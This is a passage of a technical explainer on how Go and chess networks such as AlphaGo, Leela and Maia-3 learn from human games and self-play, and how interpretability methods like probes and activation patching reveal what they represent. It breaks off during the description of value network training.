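# How neural networks learn to play games from expert games and self-play, and what patterns they learn

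## What is a game-playing network made of, and how can its inside be examined?

AlphaGo, AlphaZero, KataGo and Leela Chess Zero are programs that play the board games Go and chess with the help of a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In these programs, the network takes in a description of the board and outputs suggested moves and a forecast of the result. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, using records of games between strong human players, games the program plays against itself, or both.

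The AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in March 2016. AlphaZero followed in 2017 and played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a single method. The open-source programs KataGo, which plays Go, and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which plays chess, build on DeepMind's published work.

### The two games

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone never moves once it is on the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group with a single liberty left is in atari. A group that encloses two separate empty points, its eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent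 cannot fill both at once. Players call such a group alive, and a group that cannot escape capture dead. Each player aims to fence off empty points, which are called territory. White moves second and gets points in compensation, 7.5 in AlphaGo's matches.

Studies of Go networks often examine a sequence called the ladder. The attacker puts a group in atari, the defender extends it to two liberties, the attacker fills one of them, and the chase zigzags diagonally across the board. If the chase reaches the edge, the group is captured. If it first runs into another stone of the defender's colour, the group usually escapes and the attacker's stones are left with many weaknesses. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but the outcome can depend on a stone fifteen lines away.

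Chess is played on an 8 × 8 board with six kinds of piece, each with its own way of moving, and a piece captures by moving onto an enemy piece's square. Material is the total value of a side's pieces; by the usual count, a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. An attack on the king is check, and a check that the king's side cannot answer is checkmate, which ends the game. A sacrifice gives up material on purpose for something better. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. A player who judged the knight move by counting material after Black's capture would have rejected it, even though it wins.

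In principle neither game calls for judgement. Both players see everything and luck plays no part, so every position $s$ has a true value $v^*(s)$ under best play. A finished game has a known result, and any earlier position follows from the ones after it:

$$v^*(s) = \max_a \left[-v^*(s_a)\right]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and the minus sign is there because what is good for the opponent is bad for the player to move. The trouble is the size of the calculation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, put chess at about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, and Go at about 250 and 150. Multiplying out, $35^{80}$ is a number with 124 digits and $250^{150}$ is one with 360.

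Many of those sequences lead to the same positions, so there are fewer positions than sequences. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, gives estimates of $10^{47}$ positions for chess and $10^{170}$ for Go. Checkers has about $10^{18}$ positions, and researchers needed months of computer time to solve it.

### Policy and value

A program therefore has to cut down the tree of possibilities. It can reduce the depth by stopping after some moves and estimating who stands better, and the breadth by trying only plausible moves. Chess programs long made that estimate with a formula that people wrote by hand, based on factors such as material and mobility. Plaat notes that nobody found a formula for Go that was both fast and good enough.

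AlphaGo used neural networks for both cuts. The policy network gives each legal move a probability. The value network predicts who will win. In the notation of Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the AlphaZero paper,

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathbf{p}$ lists the move probabilities, and $v$ estimates the expected result on a scale from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to +1 (a win). Internally the network computes a raw score for each move, its logit. A function named softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum, so that the results are positive and add up to 1.

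AlphaGo had separate networks for choosing moves and evaluating positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017), used one network for both, as do AlphaZero and Leela. In all three, a shared body does most of the computing, and two small final parts, the policy head and the value head, produce the outputs.

Researchers compare the strength of such programs in Elo, a rating scale on which only differences matter. The expected score of player A against player B is

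$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means 64% and a lead of 230 means 79%. (The AlphaGo paper prints the formula with $e$ in place of 10, which would turn 230 points into 64%; the 79% that it also states fits only the base-ten version.) A rating holds for the pool of opponents that produced it. For Leela's policy network playing without any search, Jenner and colleagues report over 2,600 on the chess website Lichess. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network and measured 2,268 in a tournament of their own.

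### From board to activations

The older design, the convolutional network, receives the board as a stack of grids, or planes, filled mostly with zeros and ones. AlphaGo's policy network took 48 planes of 19 × 19 numbers. Three marked the player's stones, the opponent's stones and empty points, eight encoded the number of liberties, and two marked moves that win or escape a ladder. AlphaZero used 17 planes for Go and 119 for chess, which held recent positions and a few facts needed to apply the rules, such as the right to castle.

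A convolutional layer computes new grids from the old ones using filters, which are small windows of weights. At each point of the board, the layer multiplies the numbers inside the window by the filter's weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. It applies the same weights everywhere, so a filter that picks out a stone in atari does so in the corner as well as in the centre. The AlphaGo version that played matches had 192 filters in each layer, so every point had 192 numbers, called activations, after each layer.

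Adding layers lets a network's activations depend on more distant points. AlphaGo's first layer had windows of 5 × 5 points and the next eleven had windows of 3 × 3, so a first-layer activation depends on points up to two lines away, and each further layer adds one line. By layer 12, an activation depends on points up to 13 lines away, but the opposite edge of the board is 18 lines from a corner. A stone on the far side could therefore affect AlphaGo's raw score for a corner move only through input planes that already summarised information about distant points, as the ladder planes did.

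Later networks used residual blocks to go deeper. These blocks compute $x + g(x)$ instead of $g(x)$, so each one adds a correction to its input and passes the sum on. AlphaZero's chess network had 19 of them, according to *Chess AI* (2021). This structure is convenient for studying the inside of a network because the activations form a running total to which every block contributes.

Convolutions suit Go better than chess, as the AlphaZero paper noted. Go's rules are the same all over the board and depend on adjacent points, whereas in chess a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can cross the board in one move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) also identifies the small reach of convolutions as a weakness in chess, and Leela's developers moved to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer works on a list of tokens, which represent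 pieces of text in a language model and the 64 squares of the board in Leela.

Sandmann and colleagues describe the steps in the network they studied. Each square starts with 112 numbers about the current position, the seven before it, castling rights and so on, plus 64 numbers that mark which squares some piece could reach from there on an empty board. A learned transformation turns these 176 numbers into 768. Fifteen layers follow, and each does two things. First comes attention, in which every square collects information from the others. For squares $i$ and $j$ the layer computes a weight

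$$w_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{ij}\right)$$

where the vectors $q_i$ (the query) and $k_j$ (the key) come from the activations of the two squares, $d$ is the length of those vectors, and $b_{ij}$ is a term that the layer computes from the whole position. Square $i$ then adds up what the other squares offer, in proportion to the weights. Twenty-four such units, the attention heads, run side by side in each layer. In the second step a small network processes each square's numbers separately.

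*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two terms in the formula with an example in which the querying square, c1, holds a white rook. The query–key term is large for important pieces, and the $b$ term is large for squares a rook's move away. Together they single out a black knight on c5 that is pinned, meaning it cannot move without exposing something more valuable behind it. The square c1 can receive information from c5 within a single layer.

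After every layer the network holds 64 × 768 = 49,152 activations. At the end, the policy head computes two vectors for each square, one for moves that start there and one for moves that end there. A move's score is the product of its starting square's first vector and its destination square's second. The value head uses all 64 squares to compute the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Newer Leela networks have the same shape but are larger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of them, BT4, has 1,024 numbers per square and 32 attention heads.

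Monroe and colleagues put a transformer with 191 million weights and a convolutional network with 195 million into the same Leela search, and the transformer was more than 100 Elo stronger at each of three time limits. When the policy head chose moves without search, the transformer was 278 Elo stronger. These were two finished networks, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. A more controlled test, on small networks with the same training data, isolated the $b$ term and found that it added 83 Elo compared with a simple fixed encoding of the squares.

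### Monte Carlo tree search

During play, the network usually works inside a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The search builds a tree with the current position at its root and stores three numbers for every move $a$ from a position $s$: the prior $P(s,a)$, which is the probability the policy output gives the move; the visit count $N(s,a)$, which is how many times the search has gone through the move; and $Q(s,a)$, which is the average of all evaluations in the tree below the move. Each round of search, called a simulation, has four steps.

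1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search follows the highest-scoring move at each position until it arrives at a position that it has not yet expanded.
2. Expansion. It adds that position to the tree, and the policy output supplies the priors for the moves there.
3. Evaluation. The value output estimates the result. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game by a much simpler policy; Leela relies on the value head, except that it scores checkmates and drawn endings exactly.
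4. Backup. The search passes the estimate back up the path, flips its sign at every move because the players alternate, and updates $N$ and $Q$ on the way.

The score in the selection step is

$$\text{score} = Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{T}}{1 + N}$$

where $Q$, $P$ and $N$ are the move's own three numbers, $T$ is the total of the visits to all moves from the position, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. Take $c = 1$ and a position with three moves and 9 visits in total, so that the square root is 3:

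| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 3 / 9 = 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.3 × 3 / 2 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 3 / 1 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

The search visits B next, even though A has the higher prior and the better average, because eight visits have reduced A's bonus. If B's average stayed at 0.45, B would also score higher in the following round, by 0.77 to 0.71, and A would score higher in the round after that, by 0.72 to 0.70.

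The search takes longer to reach move C because the move's bonus grows only with the square root of the total number of visits. The bonus reaches 0.6 after 36 visits, but with a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.1, that would take 3,600. The search can therefore leave a strong move unexamined for a long time if the policy output gives it almost no probability. How soon the search tries a move also depends heavily on the $Q$ assigned to moves without visits. The example uses 0, but Leela uses an estimate instead.

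When time runs out, the program plays the most visited move. The AlphaGo paper prefers visits to the highest average because a few extreme evaluations can distort an average. In self-play training, the visit counts also serve as targets for the policy output. Averaging evaluations in $Q$ differs from the approach of older chess programs, which assume the best reply at every turn and so pass a single extreme evaluation straight to the root. The AlphaZero paper argues, without measuring the effect, that a network makes occasional large errors, which tend to cancel in an average. AlphaZero did beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

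### Examining the inside

Everything the network has learned affects its output through its activations, which are unlabeled. Here, "pattern" means a regularity that the network responds to, whether or not people have a name for it. Examples include a knight attacking two pieces at once, which is called a fork, and an arrangement of pawns and bishops that shifts the value output by a few points but may have no name. The narrower term "concept" means a property that people can define, such as material balance or king safety. Researchers have four basic tools for finding out which patterns and concepts a network contains.

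A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that predicts a concept from the network's activations. Researchers train it on positions for which they know the answer and test it on new ones. If it does well, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

Ablation removes one part of the computation, usually by setting its output to zero, and measures how the network's output changes. The part can be an entire attention head or a single attention weight between two squares. A large change means the network's output depended on that part in that position.

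Activation patching copies activations from one position's computation into another's. To study the knight sacrifice on g6, a researcher would add or remove one piece so that the network's top move changes. They would then run the network on the original position, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the knight move loses much of its probability, the replaced activations held information that the network's choice depended on.

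Steering means adding a chosen direction to the network's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of positions and subtract one average from the other.

Unlike the other three methods, a probe leaves the network unchanged, so it can't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. For example, material balance is a weighted sum of the input planes, so a probe could read it perfectly from the raw board, before the network has computed anything. A later layer may also carry information that the rest of the network doesn't use. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) addresses this in the usual way, first probing to establish that information is present and then intervening to establish that the model relies on it.

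Information that can be read from a network's activations does not always drive its moves. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a language model that plays a game of X's and O's. Whose turn it was could be read perfectly from the activations, but steering along the direction that separates X's turn from O's did not by itself drive the move.

Interventions can also mislead. Zeroing a part can produce activations that never occur in normal play, so a worse move may reflect general damage. An ablation that has no effect is also ambiguous, because another part may do the same work. In patching, if the altered position differs too much from the original, nearly every activation changes and the result doesn't show which ones matter. To avoid this, Jenner and colleagues generated many small alterations and kept those that changed the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected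 a weaker network, so that patching would reveal something the weaker network lacked.

The direction of copying also matters. Inserting altered activations into the original run, as they did, tests whether the information at that spot is necessary. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of language models, instead copies activations from the intact run into the altered one to test whether the information is enough to restore the original answer. A spot can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

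## What does a network learn from records of human games?

The most direct way to train a policy network is to take positions from human games and adjust the network's weights until it gives high probability to the moves the players chose. This is supervised learning, with the recorded move as the answer for each position. AlphaGo's training began this way, and researchers still use the method to build programs that play like people.

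### Predicting the next move

Training starts from random weights. For a position $s$ in which the player chose move $a$, the training step changes the weights in the direction that raises the logarithm of that move's probability:

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ stands for the policy network's weights. The effect is easiest to see on the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. If $z_b$ is the logit of move $b$, then

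$$\frac{\partial \log p(a)}{\partial z_b} = \begin{cases} 1 - p(a) & \text{if } b = a \\ -p(b) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the network gives three moves the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the expert played the first. The training step raises the first move's logit in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.5 and 0.3. If the network had already given the expert's move a probability of 0.99, the step would have raised its logit in proportion to only 0.01. Over many positions that look alike to the network, these changes cancel out once its probabilities match how often players chose each move.

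For AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. The players ranked from 6 to 9 dan, which are high amateur grades. The team set aside one million positions for testing. They added all eight rotations and reflections of each position, because these are equivalent under the rules of Go. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

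### AlphaGo's imitation of strong amateurs

In 2006, Stern, Herbrich and Graepel predicted experts' Go moves by ranking the possible moves according to the patterns of stones around them. Sutskever and Nair tried convolutional networks for the same task in 2008, and in 2015 Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and Silver trained deep convolutional networks for it, as did Clark and Storkey. The 2015 networks were weak players on their own. Silver and colleagues report that one won 11% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, and the other won 12% against the slightly weaker Fuego.

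AlphaGo's 13-layer policy network predicted 57.0% of the expert moves in the test set when it had all its input planes, and 55.7% when it had only the board and the recent moves. Both figures come from averaging the network's output over the eight orientations of the board, which was too slow for real play. The version that played matches scored 55.4%. The best earlier result from another research group was 44.4%, excluding the network by Maddison and colleagues because all four of them also worked on AlphaGo.

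The team also trained versions of the match network with fewer input planes and let them play against the full version, with no search on either side:

| Input planes | Expert moves predicted | Games won against the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Stones only (4 planes) | 47.6% | 25% |
| Plus how recently each stone was played (12) | 54.7% | 30% |
| Plus liberties (20) | 54.7% | 38% |
| All planes (48) | 55.4% | 50% |

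The last 28 planes encode facts that people chose and ordinary code computes, such as how many stones a move would capture, how many liberties it would leave, and whether a ladder works. They add 0.7 points of accuracy and 12 points of winning rate. When the inputs change, accuracy is only loosely related to strength. The liberty planes add 8 points to the winning rate and nothing to accuracy. The planes for recent moves add 7 points of accuracy but only 5 of winning rate, presumably because the location of the last stone is a strong hint about where a person will play next, whether or not that is the best place.

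When the inputs stay the same, small gains in accuracy at predicting expert moves go with large gains in strength. Widening the network from 128 to 256 filters per layer raised accuracy from 54.6% to 55.9%, and the winning rate against the 192-filter match version rose from 36% to 67%. Each player makes about 75 moves in a game, so a gain of 1.3 percentage points means roughly one more expert move per game, and one move can decide a game of Go.

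More accurate predictions also take longer to compute. Averaging over eight board orientations raised the 256-filter network's accuracy to 57.0%, but each evaluation then took 55 milliseconds instead of 7. Time limits how many positions AlphaGo's search can examine, and with the slower evaluations it won only 5% of its games against the match version.

The rollout policy, which chose the moves in AlphaGo's quick playouts, gave up accuracy for speed. It applies a softmax to a weighted sum of small patterns. Some patterns describe the 3 × 3 area around a candidate move, and others describe a diamond of 12 points around the opponent's last move, a shape taken from the 2006 work by Stern and colleagues. The team fitted the weights on 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. The rollout policy predicted only 24.2% of expert moves, but it took 2 microseconds per move, while the policy network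 took 3 milliseconds. At that speed, one processor thread could play about a thousand games to the end every second.

### Predicting players of every strength

AlphaGo's developers wanted strong moves, but a network can also be trained to predict what a player of a given level will do, including their mistakes. This is useful for teaching and for creating realistic practice opponents. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues released in 2026, is the most accurate such model for chess. They trained it on fast games played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025, sampled so that all skill levels appeared equally often.

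Maia-3 receives the ratings of both players along with the board. Training produces two vectors, $e_{\text{weak}}$ and $e_{\text{strong}}$, and a rating $k$ becomes a mixture of them:

$$e_k = \frac{5000-k}{5000}\, e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\, e_{\text{strong}}$$

The network represents a player rated 1500 by adding 0.7 of the vector for weak players to 0.3 of the vector for strong players. It attaches both players' vectors to the description of each square, so it can make different predictions for a beginner and a master in the same position.

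Maia-3, which has 79 million weights, predicted 57.1% of the moves in a test set of 884,049 positions. The previous best was 55.9%, from a model with 355 million weights that also used search. A version of Maia-3 with 5 million weights reached 55.4%. The test set omits the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and all moves after a player's clock drops below 30 seconds.

AlphaGo's 57.0% and Maia-3's 57.1% are close only by coincidence, since these percentages can be compared only between models tested on the same set of moves. A Go position has about seven times as many legal moves as a chess position, so the same percentage is harder to reach in Go. The Go test used games by strong amateurs, while the chess test covered a wide range of players, and the two test sets left out different moves.

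No model can predict human moves with 100% accuracy, because people in the same position choose differently. If half the players at some level castle and the other half push a pawn, the best possible predictor is right half the time. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy levels off near 50% for weak and intermediate players however large the model, and suggest that such play is simple to model but inconsistent. For strong players, larger models improve accuracy several times as much as they do for weaker players, and Maia-3 beat earlier models that don't use search by up to five percentage points. Showing the 5-million-weight model the seven previous positions along with the current one raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly for weaker players. The earlier moves matter little for finding the best move, but they may contain information about the player.

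Since the rating is an input, a researcher can change the level of play while leaving every weight alone. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, did this with the 23-million-weight Maia-3, which has 8 layers of 16 attention heads. The main test positions offered a fork of king and queen. Litman removed each head in turn, recorded how much the fork's logit changed, and repeated this at ratings from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. The average depth of the heads that mattered is

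$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes caused by removing heads in layer $\ell$.

This depth increased at each of the 18 steps. Between ratings 700 and 2500, it rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for pawn, bishop and rook forks. More than half of the increase for knight forks came before 1100. One head in the third layer contributed about the same amount at all ratings. The contributions of two heads in the sixth and eighth layers grew four- to eightfold, and these heads accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at 2500. So a higher rating setting mostly adds computation in later layers to that of the early layers.

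Litman also measured blunders in the same positions, to test whether the depth of forks increased only because the network became more confident about them as the rating rose. The blunders became less probable at higher ratings, but their depth still increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. A second measurement, which didn't use ablation, gave a similar result. At higher ratings, the fork's score reached 75% of its final value at a later layer.

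Litman notes that human experts also plan further ahead than novices. The parallel is loose, because a later layer is a later step of calculation and need not represent a later move in the game. Litman's puzzle data do not support a closer parallel, since the extra shift, compared with the best other move in the position, was no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one. The detailed results come from one model size and depend on hand-written rules for finding forks.

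### Learning the board from a list of moves

AlphaGo and Maia-3 receive the board as input. Other researchers give a network only the list of moves so far and train it to predict the next one, as a language model predicts the next word. The network is given neither the board nor the rules, so if its activations represent the board, training it to predict moves was enough to produce that representation.

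The best-known example uses Othello, a game on an 8 × 8 board in which players take turns placing black and white discs. Each move must trap one or more opposing discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained two versions of a small language model, Othello-GPT. One learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and the other from about 112,000 games between human players, most of them from championships. The random-games model's top choice was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 5.17% for the human-games model. Memorisation can't explain the random-games model's accuracy, because a version retrained without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, still erred in only 0.02% of the test positions.

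Probes that were simple weighted sums misclassified more than 20% of squares on both models. Small neural networks used as probes misclassified as few as 1.7% of squares in the random-games model and 9.4% in the human-games model. Li and colleagues then edited the activations so that the probe's output showed a changed disc, and checked which moves the model now predicted. Its predictions differed from the legal moves on the edited board by 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce.

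The simple probes failed because they used the labels "black" and "white". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the random-games model and replaced these labels with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. A weighted sum then classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for the colour labels. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't compute that combination. Editing also became simpler, since adding the "mine" direction for a square to the activations changed the disc's owner and left an average error of 0.10 moves.

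This model uses more than the board. From about the middle of the game onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because cruder rules are enough when few squares are empty. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) also used random games and found sparse features for edges and corners in the first layer. Features in layers 2 to 4 seemed to mark discs that could no longer change colour, though these varied between training runs of the auxiliary model. The internal board appears in other architectures too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered it from seven language models trained on Othello moves.

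The poor result on human games left open whether a network could learn to track the board from them. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the Othello team had too few human games, and trained a chess model on 16 million Lichess games. The model's input was the written record of each game, one character at a time.

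| Model | Training games | Illegal moves | Squares misread by the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | 20 million random | 0.01% | 1.7% (0.4% with "mine/yours") |
| Othello-GPT | about 112,000 human | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| Karvonen's chess model | 16 million human | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A probe misclassified about 25% of squares on an untrained copy of the chess model, compared with 0.4% on the trained model. Karvonen also erased a piece from the model's internal board while leaving the written record of the game unchanged. This edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 41% to 92%. The share was lower without the edit mainly because the model often moved the missing piece. The model therefore uses its internal board, although the edit also blurred the positions of other pieces.

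More recent tests are less favourable. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models on random games, human games and games between chess programs. They then tested each model against an opponent that chose legal moves to provoke an illegal reply. Every model made at least one illegal move, and in most of them the board that a probe could read had no causal role in the next move. Their probes read the last layer, but in Karvonen's model the board was clearest in the twelfth of 16 layers, so the two results may concern different stages of the computation.

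Balogh and Jelasity also point out that strong players avoid bad moves as reliably as illegal ones, so a model that sees only their games has little evidence for telling the two apart, whereas random games contain every kind of legal move. Human games are also an easy test. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks on 10 million human games to output the exact board after each move. On new human games, architectures with about 18 million weights or more performed almost equally well. On random games of the same length, differences remained even at 43 million weights.

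### What imitation leaves out

The training formula includes the recorded move but not the result of the game, so the loser's moves count as much as the winner's. The penalty for putting probability on a different move is the same whether that move is equally good or loses at once. The network therefore learns which moves players make often. Learning from the results of the same games is a separate problem, and AlphaGo's first attempt at a value network largely memorised those results.

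The network also averages over players. If $k$ players contribute equally and player $i$ chooses moves with probabilities $f_i$, a perfectly trained network outputs

$$\bar{f}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(a \mid s)$$

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a program that draws its moves at random from this mixture can't do better on average than the best of the players, as long as each player contributes equally in every position. This is because the program's expected result is the average of the players' expected results.

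A program can, however, always play the most probable move. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% are spread evenly over six different mistakes. Choosing moves at random in these proportions gives a mistake 60% of the time, but the most probable move is the best one. Playing it works like a vote among the players, which removes errors they don't share. If the 60% all made the same mistake, the program would make it every time.

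Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess models trained on Lichess games in which no player was rated above a fixed limit. With a limit of 1000 or 1300, the models reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always played their most probable move. The model with a limit of 1500 did not exceed that limit, which the team attributes to less variety in the players' errors. Imitation can thus produce a player clearly stronger than anyone in the training data, at least at club level and below.

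AlphaGo's supervised network, which was trained on stronger players, shows no such gain. Without search it was rated 1,517 in the team's tournament, between Pachi at 1,298 and the commercial program Zen at 1,888. Those programs had reached 2 dan and 6 dan on KGS, so the network was probably weaker than the 6 to 9 dan players it imitated. Strong players find many of their moves by reading out long sequences, and the network has to find the same moves in a single pass. Strong players also tend to read the same sequences correctly, so a vote among them has fewer scattered errors to remove.

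Training a network to imitate human games can also make it play worse than it is able to. A probe on Karvonen's chess model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained copy. The model won 69.6% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. Karvonen then steered the model with the difference between its average activations in high-rated and low-rated games. This raised its win rate to 43.2% after random openings, but only to 72.3% from the normal position. One explanation is that random opening moves resemble weak play, so the model continues to play badly because it was trained to continue games as their players would.

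## How did AlphaGo combine human games with self-play?

AlphaGo's policy network first learned to imitate strong amateurs through supervised learning, which ignored who won their games. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind then copied the network, had the copy play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted its weights according to who won. They used the improved copy to generate games for training a value network. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, describes the program as fairly standard pieces assembled at very large scale with careful engineering.

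### Learning from wins and losses

In each round of training, the current network played 128 games against one opponent. Both sides drew their moves at random from the probabilities that their networks gave, so the games differed from one another. At the end of a game, every move received a result $z$, which was +1 if the player who made the move had won and −1 if that player had lost. The training step was

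$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

where $\rho$ stands for the weights of the copy, which start out equal to the supervised weights $\sigma$. Apart from the factor $z_t$, this is the supervised formula with the program's own move in place of the expert's. After a win, training treats the winner's moves as if an expert had played them. After a loss, it pushes in the opposite direction. Methods of this kind are called policy gradient methods, and this one is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992.

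Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and plays A. A win changes the logits just as an expert's choice of A would, in proportion to +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3, and a loss reverses the signs. With a step size of 0.5, chosen large to make the effect visible, the probabilities become:

| | A (played) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After a win | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
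| After a loss | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

All of a player's moves in a game, about 75 of them, get the same $z$. A blunder in a won game therefore becomes more probable, and an excellent move in a lost game becomes less probable. The method works anyway because these mistakes tend to cancel over many games. On average, the logit of move $b$ changes in proportion to

$$p(b)\,\left[\bar{z}(b) - \bar{z}\right]$$

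where $\bar{z}(b)$ is the average result after move $b$ and $\bar{z}$ is the average result over all the moves the network plays in that position. If A, B and C win 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, their average results are 0.2, 0 and −0.2, and the overall average is −0.02. The expected changes are then +0.044 for A, +0.010 for B and −0.054 for C. A gains, but slowly, because 40% of the games in which the network plays it still push it down.

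The method therefore needs many games. AlphaGo's self-play training ran for 10,000 rounds, or 1.28 million games, and took one day on 50 graphics processors. Few Go positions recur after the opening, so the method must average mostly across different positions that produce similar activations.

Part of the noise comes from positions that were already won or lost before the move. Silver and colleagues reduced it by replacing $z_t$ with $z_t - v(s_t)$, where $v(s_t)$ is the value network's forecast. If the forecast is +0.8, a win now raises the move's probability with a weight of only 0.2, while a loss lowers it with a weight of 1.8. The average direction of training stays the same because the subtraction shifts $\bar{z}(b)$ and $\bar{z}$ equally. The value network did not exist until the self-play policy had generated its training games, so the team ran the whole procedure twice and used the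 forecasts only the second time. They report a small improvement in performance.

In each round, the network played an earlier version of itself, chosen at random from a pool. The pool began with the supervised network, and the team added the current weights every 500 rounds, about twenty times in all. Silver and colleagues explain that the random choice keeps the policy from overfitting to its current self. A network that only faced its latest version could learn tricks that beat only that version. It could also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new version beating the last but losing to an older one. The paper doesn't compare this with a run without a pool, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

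### How much stronger the policy became

With neither side using search, the self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the supervised policy it had started from, which corresponds to a lead of at least 240 Elo. It also won 85% of its games, without simulating any games itself, against Pachi, an open-source program that simulated 100,000 games before each move.

Silver and colleagues compared this 85% with the 11% that an earlier network, trained only by supervised learning, had scored against Pachi. The earlier network was the 12-layer one in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* by Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), though Dean wrongly attributes the 11% to AlphaGo's own imitation policy. The 2014 network won 47.4% of its games when Pachi ran only 10,000 simulations per move.

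AlphaGo's supervised policy was much stronger. In the 2016 tournament, it won 55% of its games against Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move. Much of the improvement from 11% to 85% therefore came from better supervised learning rather than self-play. The match between the self-play and supervised policies measures the effect of self-play more cleanly, because the self-play policy began as a copy of the supervised one.

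### Training a network to predict the winner

A search also needs to know who stands better in the positions it reaches. Ideally the value network would output $v^*(s)$, the result under best play. Dean notes that there is no direct way to get data for this, since nobody has a perfect player to supply the results. AlphaGo's developers settled for the expected result when the self-play policy plays both sides:

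$$v^{p}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[z_t \mid s_t = s,\ \text{all later moves drawn from } p\right]$$

The value network resembles the policy network up to its last few layers, which reduce the board to a single number between −1 and +1. It also has one extra input plane, which marks whether Black is to move. This plane matters because White receives 7.5 points of compensation, so positions that look identical are worth different amounts to the two colours.

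For a position $s$ from a game with result $z$, the training step is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial v_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\,\left(z - v_\theta(s)\right)$$

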